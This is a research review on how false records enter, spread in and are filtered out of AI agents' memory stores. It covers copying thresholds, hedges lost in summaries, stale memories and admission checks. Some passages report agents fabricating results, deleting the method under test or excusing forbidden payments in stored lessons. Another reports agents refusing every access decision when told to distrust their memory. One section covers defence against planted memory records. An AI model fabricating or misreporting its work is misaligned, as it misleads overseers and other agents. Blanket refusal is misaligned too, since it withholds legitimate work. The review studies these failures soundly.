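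The researchers also tried deleting records. Their most successful method judges a record by what happens after the agent uses it. Suppose the rule is to delete any record retrieved more than five times with an average score below 0.5. If the agent used a record for six tasks and succeeded at only one, the record's average is 1/6, or about 0.17, so the system deletes it. Nobody has to read the record to find the error. Xiong and colleagues therefore describe later task results as free quality labels for memory, although a person or program still has to score those tasks.

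The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right. In each column, the same judge decided what to store and, where there was deletion, scored the later tasks.

| Agent | Automatic judge | Automatic judge, with deletion | Strict judge | Strict judge, with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 31.4 | 32.0 | 38.9 | 42.7 |
| AgentDriver | 37.0 | 34.0 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 60.7 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 67.7 |

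Deletion helped all three agents with a strict judge but hurt two of them with an automatic one. The automatic judge was a language model with limited knowledge of the task, so it sometimes misjudged good work and removed useful examples.

EHRAgent did better with a smaller memory. With the automatic judge, it accumulated 1,881 records and got 31.4% of its tasks right. With the strict judge and a rule that also removed rarely used records, it kept 248 records and got 42.9% right.

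Some of this improvement came from deleting records that were correct but poor examples, because they came from tasks that looked similar to the new one but needed a different answer. The strict judge is also hard to reproduce outside an experiment, since an operator who could have people evaluate every task would have less need of an agent.

### When can one wrong record multiply?

Success rates show that bad records do harm, but not what happens to any single error. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) traces one error through a loop in which an agent repeatedly answers the same question. The store begins with a few answers to the question, some of them false. At each step, the agent retrieves k records at random, answers the question and adds its answer to the store. It never deletes anything.

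The false share, f, is the fraction of stored records that are false. The copy probability is the chance that the agent gives a false answer, which depends on how many of the k retrieved records are false. For example, an agent might give the false answer one time in ten when only one retrieved record contains it, but every time when all k do.

Suppose the store has 100 records and one of them is false, so f is 1%. If the agent retrieves five records at random, the false one is among them with probability 5/100, or 5%. Let c be the chance that the agent copies the false record when the other four are correct, and assume that the agent makes no mistakes when all five are correct. Its next answer is then false with probability 5% × c.

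A new record raises the expected false share only if its chance of being false is higher than the share of records already false, which here is 1%. That chance is 5% × c, where c is the probability that the agent copies a lone false record when it reads one, so the false share grows on average only if c is above 20%. If c is 30%, the agent's next answer is false with probability 1.5%, and the false share tends to rise. If c is 10%, the probability is 0.5%, and the share tends to fall.

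The same reasoning works for any k. When false records are rare, the chance that one is among the k retrieved is about k × f, so errors grow on average if

k × f × c > f, which simplifies to c > 1/k.

The false share cancels out, so the threshold is the same whether one record in a hundred is false or one in a thousand. The threshold falls as k rises. To stay below it, an agent that reads 20 records at a time has to resist a lone false one more than 95% of the time. That may be easier than it sounds, because the other 19 records contradict the false one.

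Chen and colleagues reach the same threshold by finding the point where the expected share of false records stays constant. Their experiments used k = 8, for which the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%. The formula applies when the agent adds one record per step and removes none. It does not account for new mistakes, which would add errors even if the agent never copied an old one.

### Two outcomes from the same start

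In the main experiment, the question was about an invented company, such as "Baldrix Holdings", and an invented figure, such as 68.91 million. False records gave the figure with one digit changed. A model could not have learned the right answer in training, so it had to rely on the records. The prompt was a plain question, with no warning that any record might be wrong. Each store began with ten records and gained 150 more. The researchers used five fairly small models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, both from spring 2025.

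When nine of the ten starting records were false, the first 15 runs split into two groups. Eight stores ended between 7% and 31% false, and seven ended between 51% and 99% false. The researchers then ran each model 44 times, for a total of 220 runs. Of these stores, 39 ended in the low range, 173 in the high range, and eight in between. If the final shares had been spread evenly, about 45 would have ended in between.

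An average is a poor summary of such results. The mean false share at the end of the 220 runs was 79%, but only 18 stores finished within ten percentage points of it.

Two of Gemma's runs show how much outcomes can differ. Both stores began with nine false records out of ten, and in both runs the agent retrieved seven false records and one true one on the first step. In one run, it gave the true answer first and in 148 of its 150 answers overall, and the store ended 7% false. No records were lost from that store; the nine original false ones were still there among far more true ones. In the other run, the agent gave the false answer first and repeated it 146 times, leaving a single true record among 160.

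The researchers checked whether having two possible answers was enough to produce the gap in the middle. They replaced the model with a weighted coin that gave a false answer 30% of the time whatever the store contained, and 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle. The middle emptied in the real runs because the models became more likely to answer falsely as they retrieved more false records. Each false answer therefore raised the chance of another, and each true answer lowered it.

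A simulation that used only the copy probabilities reproduced how often the error took over to within nine percentage points for every model. Those probabilities came from the same runs, but the method still worked when the researchers measured them on half the topics and predicted the results for the other half. It needed many topics, though. With probabilities measured on only three, the simulation predicted that the error would take over in 8.5% of Gemma's runs, but it took over in 68%.

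When the false share starts at 90%, the expected direction of change is a poor guide to individual runs. For four of the five models, the share was expected to fall on average, yet the error took over in at least 68% of every model's runs. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the change over the first two steps matched the final outcome.

Early luck alone does not explain why the runs ended differently, although one answer matters a lot in a store of ten records. If it did, raising the starting size from 10 to 80 records should have reduced the spread of outcomes by a factor of 2.83, but the spread fell by a factor of only 1.07. Chen and colleagues conclude that successive answers within a run are more alike than independent draws would be, and they have no explanation for it. The topic may be part of the reason, since each run had its own invented company and figure, and the topic accounted for most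 of the variation between runs. Gemma's two runs may therefore have differed for reasons other than chance.

The error could take over even when it started in a minority of the records. In a smaller test with one model, it did so in half the runs that began with one false record in ten, and in 75% of those that began with half the records false.

### Facts that a model already knows

A model that learned a fact in training has some protection against a false record of it. To measure this protection, Chen and colleagues replaced the invented figures with 36 real facts about capital cities and used another real capital as the planted error. The stores began with one false record in ten.

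The 1/k threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs (98%). In a comparison with invented facts, it was right in 39 of 40. These are good results for a rule with no adjustable numbers, though if nearly all the runs went the same way, always predicting that direction would also score well. The rule predicts only the direction of change, so an operator can't use it to estimate how much of the store will end up false.

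Before running the loop, the researchers asked the models each question ten times with an empty store to measure how well they knew the answer. When every retrieved record was false, the models copied the error 71% of the time in the third of cases where they knew least and 41% of the time in the third where they knew most. Knowledge made copying less likely, but a model could often give the right capital from training and still repeat a wrong one that its records agreed on.

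Prior knowledge doesn't appear in the threshold itself. It matters because it can bring the copy probability below the threshold.

The models copied a unanimous error every time when the facts were invented, and 70% of the time for the least familiar real facts. Chen and colleagues therefore regard the invented company as an upper limit on the risk. But it may be the more realistic test for many agents, because their notes often concern matters that no model could have learned in training, such as the upload limit of one company's payments service.

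### Do larger models resist better?

Chen and colleagues predicted that the error would take over in fewer than half the runs with larger, commercial models. It took over in 85% of those runs, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released that model in September 2025 and has since released much stronger ones, so the result is evidence about models from a year ago.

Intelligence can also help only so much in this experiment. Many of the agreeing records were copies of the agent's own earlier answers, but they were bare statements, so the model couldn't tell from them that they shared a source. A real agent might be able to look the company up, but the agents in these runs could not.

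### What ranking by similarity changes

Most real memory stores fetch the records closest in meaning to the current task, and few select them at random. When Chen and colleagues replaced random selection with this kind of ranking, the results changed a great deal, as the table shows.

| Starting records | Error took over, random selection | Error took over, similarity ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 false | 53% | 3% |
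| 9 in 10 false | 93% | 100% |

The ranking couldn't favour the true figure, because the question contained neither figure and was equally close to both kinds of record. Because the question never changed, the ranking kept returning the same records. In one check it produced an identical set of eight on 59 consecutive steps, while random selection never repeated a set. Given the same records each time, the agent kept giving much the same answer, so a mostly clean store stayed clean and a mostly false one filled up with false records.

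The 1/k threshold doesn't apply in that situation, because it assumes that every record is equally likely to be selected. With a fixed ranking, the agent never sees a false record outside the top k and always sees one inside it. An error's position in the ranking can then matter more than how rare it is.

The researchers also tried filling some of the eight places by ranking and the rest at random. When one record in ten was false at the start, the error took over in 45% of runs with no places filled by ranking, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and none with eight. The error clearly tended to take over less often as ranking filled more places, though the decline wasn't steady and each figure comes from only 20 runs. An agent at work probably falls between the extremes, since it meets related questions in different words and its ranking changes with the wording.

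### When records can leave the store

The results also depend on the store never deleting records. If one of the original ten records is true, it is still there after 150 steps, when the store holds 160 records, so at most 159 of them (99.4%) can be false. Several stores ended at or very near that limit.

The surviving true records can still produce right answers. Chen and colleagues built stores that were at least half false and asked each question eight times, with a new random selection from the store each time. At least one of the eight answers was right 38 percentage points more often than a single answer was. An agent that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have the right one in its store, though it can't tell from eight conflicting answers alone which to trust.

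If the agent can delete or overwrite records, it can lose the last correct one, and the answer is then gone from the store. Deletion can also remove the error, as it did for the agents that Xiong and colleagues tested with a strict judge. Chen and colleagues cite a separate model by Yang and colleagues, in which the agent replaces entries in its memory and the proportion of wrong entries settles at a steady level between none and all. Many practical systems combine the two designs by keeping every record but searching only recent ones, and neither analysis covers that case.

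Chen and colleagues also planted the errors themselves, at a rate of at least one in ten. Their experiments show what happens after a mistake enters a small store on one topic, but not how often agents write such mistakes or how often real stores fill with them.

### Does contamination only accumulate?

Chen and colleagues say their result challenges earlier research that they describe as treating contamination of an agent's memory as a one-way process. In that account, an agent stores an error, retrieves it, makes further errors and stores those too, so its memory steadily gets worse. The 173 stores that filled with the error fit this account, but the 39 that ended mostly true do not, because they began 90% false and improved without outside help.

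AgentDriver's performance also moved in both directions, falling further behind its error-free twin when it stored everything and catching up when a strict judge chose the records. AgentDriver needed the judge to improve, while the stores in the simplified loop sometimes recovered through the models' own answers. Recovery without a judge requires some true records for the agent to find, or a model that can already supply the fact without them.

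Contamination may also not appear at all. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text. Memory improved the agent's performance, and over 100 to 200 tasks the researchers saw no sign of the contamination they had designed their system to remove. To study it, they had to make 75% of the memory entries synthetic distractors. Mistakes may be unusually easy to notice in household tasks, since an agent that looks for a mug in the wrong cupboard soon finds that it isn't there.

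A short trial is a weak test of an agent's memory because outcomes vary between runs. When Gemma's store started 90% false, it ended mostly true in about a third of runs. An operator who saw only one of those runs could easily conclude that the system corrects its own mistakes, although the store would more likely fill with the error on the next run.

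## Why do agents treat a remembered claim as settled?

In the loop experiments, the agents had little to consult except their own records. Agents in practical use can often check a remembered claim against a web page or the user's latest message, but many act on it without doing so. One reason is that summarising tends to remove words that express doubt, so the claim already looks settled when the agent reads it. Agents also tend to follow advice they find in memory, and often fail to notice that later events have made a memory out of date.

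### How summaries lose doubt

Qualifications are easy to cut because a sentence usually still makes sense without them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They classed a conclusion as broad if it described people or things in general, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One trial, for example, found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, without limiting the claim to a dose or a period.

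Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When simply asked to summarise them, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 broad conclusions and LLaMA 3.3 produced 89. Two Claude models produced 31 and 40, and neither differed significantly from the originals across the whole analysis. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. For a set of full-length articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts had written for a medical digest.

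The test is strict, because a change of tense is often harmless and many of the broad summaries still contained a "may" or a "suggests". The models date from early 2025 or before. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated general scientific statements more highly than either laypeople or experts did, which is a possible cause of the broad summaries.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. That model's judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. For example, one radiology report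 listed a lung disease among several possible explanations for an X-ray finding, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

Repeated paraphrasing can overstate the certainty of more claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

No setting dependably prevents this. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they set the randomness of a model's output to zero, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that controlling randomness reduced distortion in chains of translations. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word, which amounts to the same setting, made models distort certainty more. These studies measured different things, so all three results may be right.

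### A hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested much longer chains. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries, gave it to Gemini 3 Flash, and asked the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Each result went to a fresh copy of the model, for 100 relays. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 of the 26 tracked details (34%) survived. Most losses came in the first 20 relays. Names and other main elements tended to last, while quotations, attributions and hedges disappeared. Asking for a final version for a human reader restored almost none of what was lost.

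In a separate test, texts that started with different levels of certainty all drifted towards moderate confidence along the chains, so tentative claims became firmer and emphatic ones became weaker. This still helps an error to become settled, because a rumour and a careful measurement end up sounding alike. Human readers remembered fewer facts from the relayed texts than from the originals, yet rated the relayed texts as more credible.

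### From hearsay to a stored fact

Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short facts for an agent to retrieve later. In an example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), someone says they heard that Alice was promoted this morning. The memory product stores a dated statement that Alice became an administrator. An agent later reads this and gives Alice access that she should not have. Nothing in the conversation confirmed the promotion, but the stored statement no longer shows that it was based on hearsay.

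In Kwon (2026), *Manufactured Confidence*, both products turned a planted, tentative remark about Alice into a flat statement in all ten trials, while a store that kept the original wording never did. This may happen less often with ordinary material. Among the faulty memories that Kwon examined for *FACTWASH*, the fault was lost doubt in 55% of those from conversational hearsay but only 7% of those from business email.

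Developers tune these systems to save words while still answering likely questions, and a hedge such as "reportedly" is easily lost because it is seldom part of the answer. If so, writing the doubt as a separate piece of information should protect it. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Explicit, Not Longer* with 60 claims, each written once with its doubt in brackets and once with the same doubt in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then compressed each version along with several other notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt 30% of the time with labels and 14% with brackets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it 56% of the time with labels and 41% with brackets. Lengthening the bracketed remark did not help.

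The limits were very tight, at 12 or 25 words for eight notes, so the results are better evidence of the value of labels than of how often doubt is lost in practice. A memory can also go beyond the passage it cites and still be sound. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) searched the wider interaction history and found support for nearly 60% of the memories whose citations were insufficient.

### Agents that read other agents' papers

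A claim that has lost its hedge can spread further when agents share their findings. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built an archive where agents upload research papers for other agents to find and use. They asked agents to invent prompting techniques that would improve a small model's score on 500 mathematics problems. Before each new project, the agents read five earlier papers from the archive. Over 40 papers, the best score rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. Agents without access to earlier agents' papers got stuck at about 73.4% to 73.8%.

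Some of the papers reported results that did not match the experiments. A component meant to fix programming errors sometimes deleted the method under test, or wrote code that printed realistic scores from random numbers. In other cases the program failed and the model made up the results. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that their scoring of the papers encouraged this, since an automatic reviewer probably gave better scores to papers that reported higher results.

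The researchers checked the programs by hand before reporting any scores. But other agents could retrieve each paper as soon as it was uploaded, and a paper with invented results would look much like one with real results. The experiment showed that sharing helped, though it was not designed to trace how far an invented result would spread.

A later audit, *Beyond the Text* (2026), suggests that such mismatches are common. It examined 96 collections of code and results from research agents and found at least one inconsistency in 28 of them. Some were minor, such as missing documentation, but the most common kind was code that did something materially different from what the paper described. In eight cases the code reproduced the reported numbers but did not support the paper's claims, so an agent that only reran the code would have found nothing wrong.

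### Confident wording counts for more than the source

An agent might still discount a claim if it knew the claim came from an unreliable source. To test this, Kwon put the false claim that Alice was an administrator into the memory of five models, worded in several ways, and asked them to decide on her access requests. When the claim was worded as plain fact, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests, a figure determined by the mix of requests. Adding the words "a user states" lowered the rate to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but made little or no difference to the other four models.

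Tentative wording had much more effect. With "probably", two models granted nothing and the others granted between 24% and 40%. With "recorded but never verified", the rate was at most 1%. But most models treated "reportedly" almost like a flat assertion. These were artificial scenarios in which the agent had no other information about Alice's role, but they show why a lost hedge matters, since the agents could act cautiously when the doubt was still in the record.

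### Following a wrong memory

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, studied agents that had information besides their memory, because they were operating websites and could see each page. Each agent attempted the same task twice from the same starting point, once with a memory and once without. The researchers removed randomness from the model's choices, so any difference between the two runs came from the memory.

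The wrong memories were plausible. They referred to real buttons and menus on the site, but following them led to the wrong result. A separate model judged that the agent's first action followed the memory in 63% to 72% of runs, depending on the agent's model. The table compares success on the tasks where the agent followed the memory.

| Model | Runs that followed the memory | Success without it | Success with it | Loss in percentage points (95% interval) |
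|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47 of 75 | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 42 of 67 | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53 of 77 | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 of 75 | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 51 of 77 | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

The wrong memory reduced the stronger models' success more because they would have completed more tasks without it. Qwen3.5 27B completed 25 of its 51 tasks without the memory and 12 with it, while Gemma 4 E4B went from 11 of 47 to 10. Stronger models were not much less likely to follow the memory's advice, and when they followed it, the success rates of all the models fell to between 17% and 31%.

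The pattern has exceptions, since Gemma 4 26B started well above Qwen3.5 9B but lost slightly less. For three of the five models the interval includes zero, so those losses could be due to chance. The selection of tasks probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers chose 77 tasks on which an early memory had changed the outcome for at least one of the two Qwen models. They also wrote the memories for these tasks by hand.

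They therefore built a second set of 231 tasks, which they did not select by how models had responded to memory. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the memories, and the researchers reviewed them. Wrong memories lowered the success rates of four models by 9.5 to 26 percentage points, and the stronger models again lost more. This time the estimated loss among runs that the memory had diverted was clearly above zero for every model. Memories from unrelated tasks changed success by less than three points, so the extra text alone does not explain the losses. Because every task contained a deliberate trap, the results show how much harm a bad memory can do, but not how often agents meet one. None of the models was among the leading ones of late 2026.

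Few agents recovered after a wrong memory diverted them. On the original websites, only 7% to 15% of diverted runs returned to the path the agent took without the memory. Showing the wrong memory at every step did more harm than showing it once at the start, and the difference was significant for Qwen3.5 27B. Many memory systems keep retrieved records in the model's context throughout a task, so an agent may read the same bad advice again just after a page has contradicted it. This readiness to follow memory also lets a single false record lead to more once an agent stores its own results.

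### Memories that have expired

A memory can be accurate when the agent stores it and become false later. In Kwon's tests, mem0 and LangMem updated Alice's role if somebody mentioned in the same conversation that she had lost it. If the change happened elsewhere, the agent received no evidence of it, so the stored fact stayed as it was and the agent granted 69% to 75% of her requests. Agents also miss changes that users mention.

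Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a test around changes that a user implies without stating. A user says that he cycles to work every day, and months later says that he has broken his leg. Nothing in the second message mentions cycling, but an assistant planning his journey to work should notice that the old routine no longer applies. The test has 400 such scenarios, which models wrote and human experts reviewed. The researchers hid the two conversations in long histories of unrelated chat and asked three questions about each pair:

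- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a question that assumes the old fact, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan
- an ordinary request, such as help with this week's commute

The table shows the percentage of answers that accounted for the change. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems built on the small model GPT-4o mini, and the others are models that received the conversation history directly.

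| System | Direct question | Question assuming the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model, usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but in most cases it accepted the fact when the question assumed it was true. It also did worse when a change affected the old memory only indirectly, as the broken leg affects cycling. It answered 69% of direct questions correctly in those cases, compared with 92% when both statements were about the same thing, such as where the user lived.

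Failure to find the new information explains only part of the problem. LightMem retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still got 99% of those wrong. The old record usually ranked first because it was more similar to the question. For example, a question about a bicycle resembles a memory about cycling more than one about a leg. LightMem had also seldom marked the old record for updating when the new information arrived.

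Chao and colleagues designed CUPMEM to decide, when it stores a new message, which older memories that message affects. This made it much more resistant to false assumptions, but it scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests.

Some of the scenarios have debatable answers. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is meant to conclude that the user has moved, though it might reasonably think the user was on holiday. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may well score higher.

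### Looking for false memories inside the model

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory as false for a new task if relying on it makes the agent do much worse there than on the tasks the memory came from. This can happen because the agent learned a coincidence, its surroundings changed, or new information contradicts what it knew. Under this definition, a false memory need not contain a false statement. "Drive on the right" is correct in the United States but dangerous for an agent that has moved to Britain.

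Their test, FAME, looks at the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally before it produces an answer. The researchers give the model its remembered examples with a familiar question, then the same examples with a question about a changed situation, and measure how far and in which direction the hidden states move. A large movement is a warning sign when the memory should carry over to the new situation, as is too little movement when the agent should adapt.

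FAME's AUROC ranged from 76.2% to 96.7% across the three kinds of false memory. AUROC is the chance that FAME gives a randomly chosen false memory a higher warning score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 50%. Tran and colleagues found that monitoring answers alone often missed false memories. On more realistic tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, FAME beat the best alternative by 3.4 to 23.3 percentage points.

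The test requires access to the model's internal states, which companies rarely give customers. Someone must also imagine the changed situation and decide whether the memory should still apply there. FAME can check whether an agent would adapt to a change its operator has foreseen, but it can't detect that the world has changed.

### When following memory is sensible

Agents have memories so that they can rely on them. If an agent tests the payments service's upload limit before every upload, its note about the limit saves no work. In AgentRxiv, the agents that built on earlier papers did better than those that could not, although some of the papers were unreliable.

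Helpful memories also produced large gains in the 231 tasks with traps. Qwen3.5 27B gained 30.7 percentage points from helpful memories and lost 21.2 from wrong ones. Suppose that a share *p* of its memories is wrong and the rest are helpful. If it uses them all, its success rate changes on average by

30.7 × (1 − *p*) − 21.2 × *p*,

which is positive as long as fewer than 59% of the memories are wrong. Chen, Bai and Yuille also tried adding a warning to verify before acting. It reduced the loss from wrong memories by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the gain from helpful ones by 11. By the same reasoning, the warning is worthwhile only if more than 39% of the memories are wrong.

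These thresholds are too favorable to memory for two reasons. First, the gains were unusually large because some of the helpful memories contained a value that the agent needed and could not find on the page. When agents used automatically generated memories on 684 ordinary website tasks, one Qwen model gained 1.7 points and the other lost 1.9. Second, the calculation treats every failure as equally serious. An agent that controls access to confidential files may need to doubt its memories even if only one in a hundred is wrong.

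An agent can also use its memory only when it needs help. Chen, Bai and Yuille had agents attempt each task without memory and retry with a helpful memory only if they failed. On the original websites, Qwen3.5 27B completed 50.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 41.6% when it used the memory from the start. The method requires knowing that the first attempt failed, which is easy in a benchmark but often hard elsewhere. It also can't be used for actions the agent has only one chance to get right.

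Telling agents to distrust their memory is not much use when a decision depends on a single memory. Kwon told the access agents not to trust what they remembered about Alice, and all five models then refused to decide on any request, even when the memory was correct. When Kwon also gave three of the models a staff directory, they made every decision correctly. The directory was always right in this test, but if somebody had filled it in from the same remark about Alice, it would have confirmed the error.

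## Can checks keep errors out of memory?

A developer can try to keep false claims out of an agent's memory instead of asking the agent to doubt what it remembers. An admission check is a test that a record must pass before the agent stores it. Its value depends on what it compares the record with. A check that uses only the agent's own notes can approve a mistake because the notes already contain it.

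### Comparing a claim with its source

Many memory systems already select what to store, but usually by whether a record is relevant, new or likely to be useful. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, point out that scores for these qualities can't show whether a record is false. If a document gives Alice's graduation year as 2012 and the agent records it as 2015, the agent's note is as relevant and new as a correct one would be.

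In their check, a language model reads the proposed fact and the text it came from, then rates how strongly the text supports the fact, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The model does this five times, and the fact is stored if the average rating is at least 0.7.

Zhang and Li tested this on three collections in which half the facts were false. With the model Qwen2.5 32B, the false share of stored facts fell from 50% to 1.2% for short, clear texts that a model had written, but only to 34.1% and 36.7% for two sets of longer conversations. These percentages imply that the check admitted 29 of 50 true facts and 15 of 50 false ones in the first set of conversations, and 38 of 41 true facts and 22 of 41 false ones in the second. A true fact was therefore only about twice as likely to pass as a false one. The best models cut the false share to 19% in the first set of conversations.

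When errors are rarer, the check throws away more true notes for each false one it catches. Suppose five of an agent's next 100 notes are false. At the rates from the first set of conversations, the check would keep out three or four of them and throw away 40 true ones. Zhang and Li found that the check mostly rejected true facts that the speakers had only implied or had spread over many turns.

Asking the model repeatedly added little. On the short texts, the proportion of stored facts that were true rose by at most slightly more than one percentage point when the model gave ten ratings instead of one. The gain was presumably small because a model that misreads a passage once tends to misread it again.

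The conversation tests were also easier than real use in one respect. The check looked for support in the agent's memory, where the researchers had already placed the correct version of each fact, so every false claim contradicted a stored record. An agent that hears a claim for the first time has no record to check it against. The check will also pass an accurate note of what a source said when the source is wrong.

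### When agreement protects the error

*A-MemGuard*, a defence presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, aims to stop attackers who plant records that look harmless when read alone. Before the agent acts on a memory, the system compares the reasoning that several related memories lead to and flags any memory that conflicts with the rest. It also turns each failure it detects into a lesson, stored separately, for the agent to consult before later actions. On several benchmarks, it cut the success rate of attacks by more than 95% with little loss in ordinary performance.

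Comparing memories works against an attacker as long as genuine records outnumber planted ones. But correct records may not outnumber an agent's own mistakes, because the agent may have copied those mistakes many times.

In Chen and colleagues' loop, an agent keeps answering the same question from its stored answers. They added a simple check of this kind, which let the agent store a new answer only if that answer agreed with the majority of the records the agent had just read.

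Suppose a store holds five records of a company's revenue, three false and two true, and an agent reads the whole store each time it answers. It then answers ten times, giving the true figure six times and the false one four times. If it stores every answer, seven of the 15 records are false, or 47%. If it stores only answers that match the majority of existing records, it rejects all six true answers and stores all four false ones, each of which enlarges the false majority. Seven of the nine records are then false, or 78%.

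The check reinforces whichever kind of record, true or false, is in the majority. If the store had started with three true records and two false ones, the same check would have kept out the four false answers. Two of the final 11 records would then have been false (18%), compared with six of 15 (40%) without the check.

The experiments followed this pattern. With all five models, the check helped or made no difference when one starting record in ten was false, and did harm or made no difference when nine in ten were false. In a further test, three models started with stores of mostly false records. The stores ended on average 73%, 75% and 93% false without the check, and more than 99% false with it. Some of those stores would have recovered through the models' own correct answers, which the check discarded.

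Chen and colleagues caution that the five models don't count as five separate confirmations, because the check forces nearly the same result whatever the model does. They don't claim that more elaborate checks fail in this way. ConsistencyGate should avoid the problem when it compares a note with an outside document. When it looks for support in the agent's own memory, as it did in the conversation tests, a false majority might mislead it too, but nobody has tested that.

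### Separating the agent that acts from those that judge

An agent that reviews its own work may defend its mistakes. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call one form of this the "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent makes an error during a task, then endorses or excuses it in a lesson it stores for later. In their example, a customer-service agent tries to charge a reservation change to a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so the lesson still recommends the forbidden payment. The term would not apply if the agent had stored an accurate note that the payment failed.

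The Execute-Distill-Verify method divides the work among three models. Two of them separately carry out the same task, twice each. The third compares the four attempts with the task's rules and the system's responses, then writes candidate lessons. The first two models vote on each lesson without consulting each other, and the lesson enters memory only if both approve.

Human annotators examined stored lessons from a set of retail tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. They found the trap in 22% of lessons when an agent reviewed a single attempt of its own, 11% when one model made four attempts and compared them, and 5% with Execute-Distill-Verify.

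The review stage removed most incorrect lessons and some correct ones. Of every 100 candidate lessons, 80 were correct, and the two reviewers would approve about 66 of those and about two of the 20 incorrect ones. A correct lesson was nearly seven times as likely to pass as an incorrect one.

Two votes provide more evidence than one only if the reviewers make different mistakes. One reviewer approved 40% of the incorrect lessons and the other 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 12.8% of them (40% × 32%), and both actually approved 12%. These two models therefore showed no sign of tending to make the same mistakes on this pool of lessons, though Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons it contained.

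The table shows how often an agent completed retail tasks with memories built in different ways. It also shows how much text the models processed while building each memory, relative to an agent reviewing a single attempt of its own.

| How the lessons were produced | Cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 82.2% |
| One attempt, reviewed by the same agent | 1.00 | 82.9% |
| Four attempts by one model, compared | 1.63 | 86.0% |
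| The same, with review by two other models | 1.86 | 86.4% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify with one model in every role | 1.85 | 86.6–87.1% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify without the final review | 1.75 | 87.1% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | 1.85 | 88.6% |

The vote accounts for little of the improvement, raising success by 0.4 percentage points in one system and 1.5 in the other. Making several attempts and comparing them seems to matter more, although the versions differ in several ways and the gaps in success are small.

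These agents were repeating tasks they had already learned from. On new tasks in three kinds of customer service, agents with no memory completed 76.4%. Agents that had reviewed single attempts of their own completed 76.5%, so their lessons barely helped. Agents completed 81.1% with lessons from four attempts by one model, and 85.1% with Execute-Distill-Verify.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the harm from individual traps. They chose new tasks for which the agent retrieved a lesson that annotators had identified as a trap, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. With the bad lesson in place, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs. It still made the error in 30% of runs when the lesson was removed, and in 20% when the lesson was corrected.

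The reviewers only read the existing records and never rerun the task to test a lesson. They are the same models that made the attempts, so whatever caused an error may also keep them from catching it. Zhu and colleagues stopped adding to the memory before testing it, so the results don't show whether the method would keep the memory free of errors over months of use.

### Why early checks count for more

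A person or a trusted database can supply facts that the agent's own records lack, but such checks take money or time. Chen and colleagues asked when an agent should use a limited number of them. Their stores again began with nine false records out of ten. Over 150 steps, they added a fixed number of true records, either at the start, at regular intervals or at the end. The table gives the share of runs in which the error took over, which was 47% without any added records.

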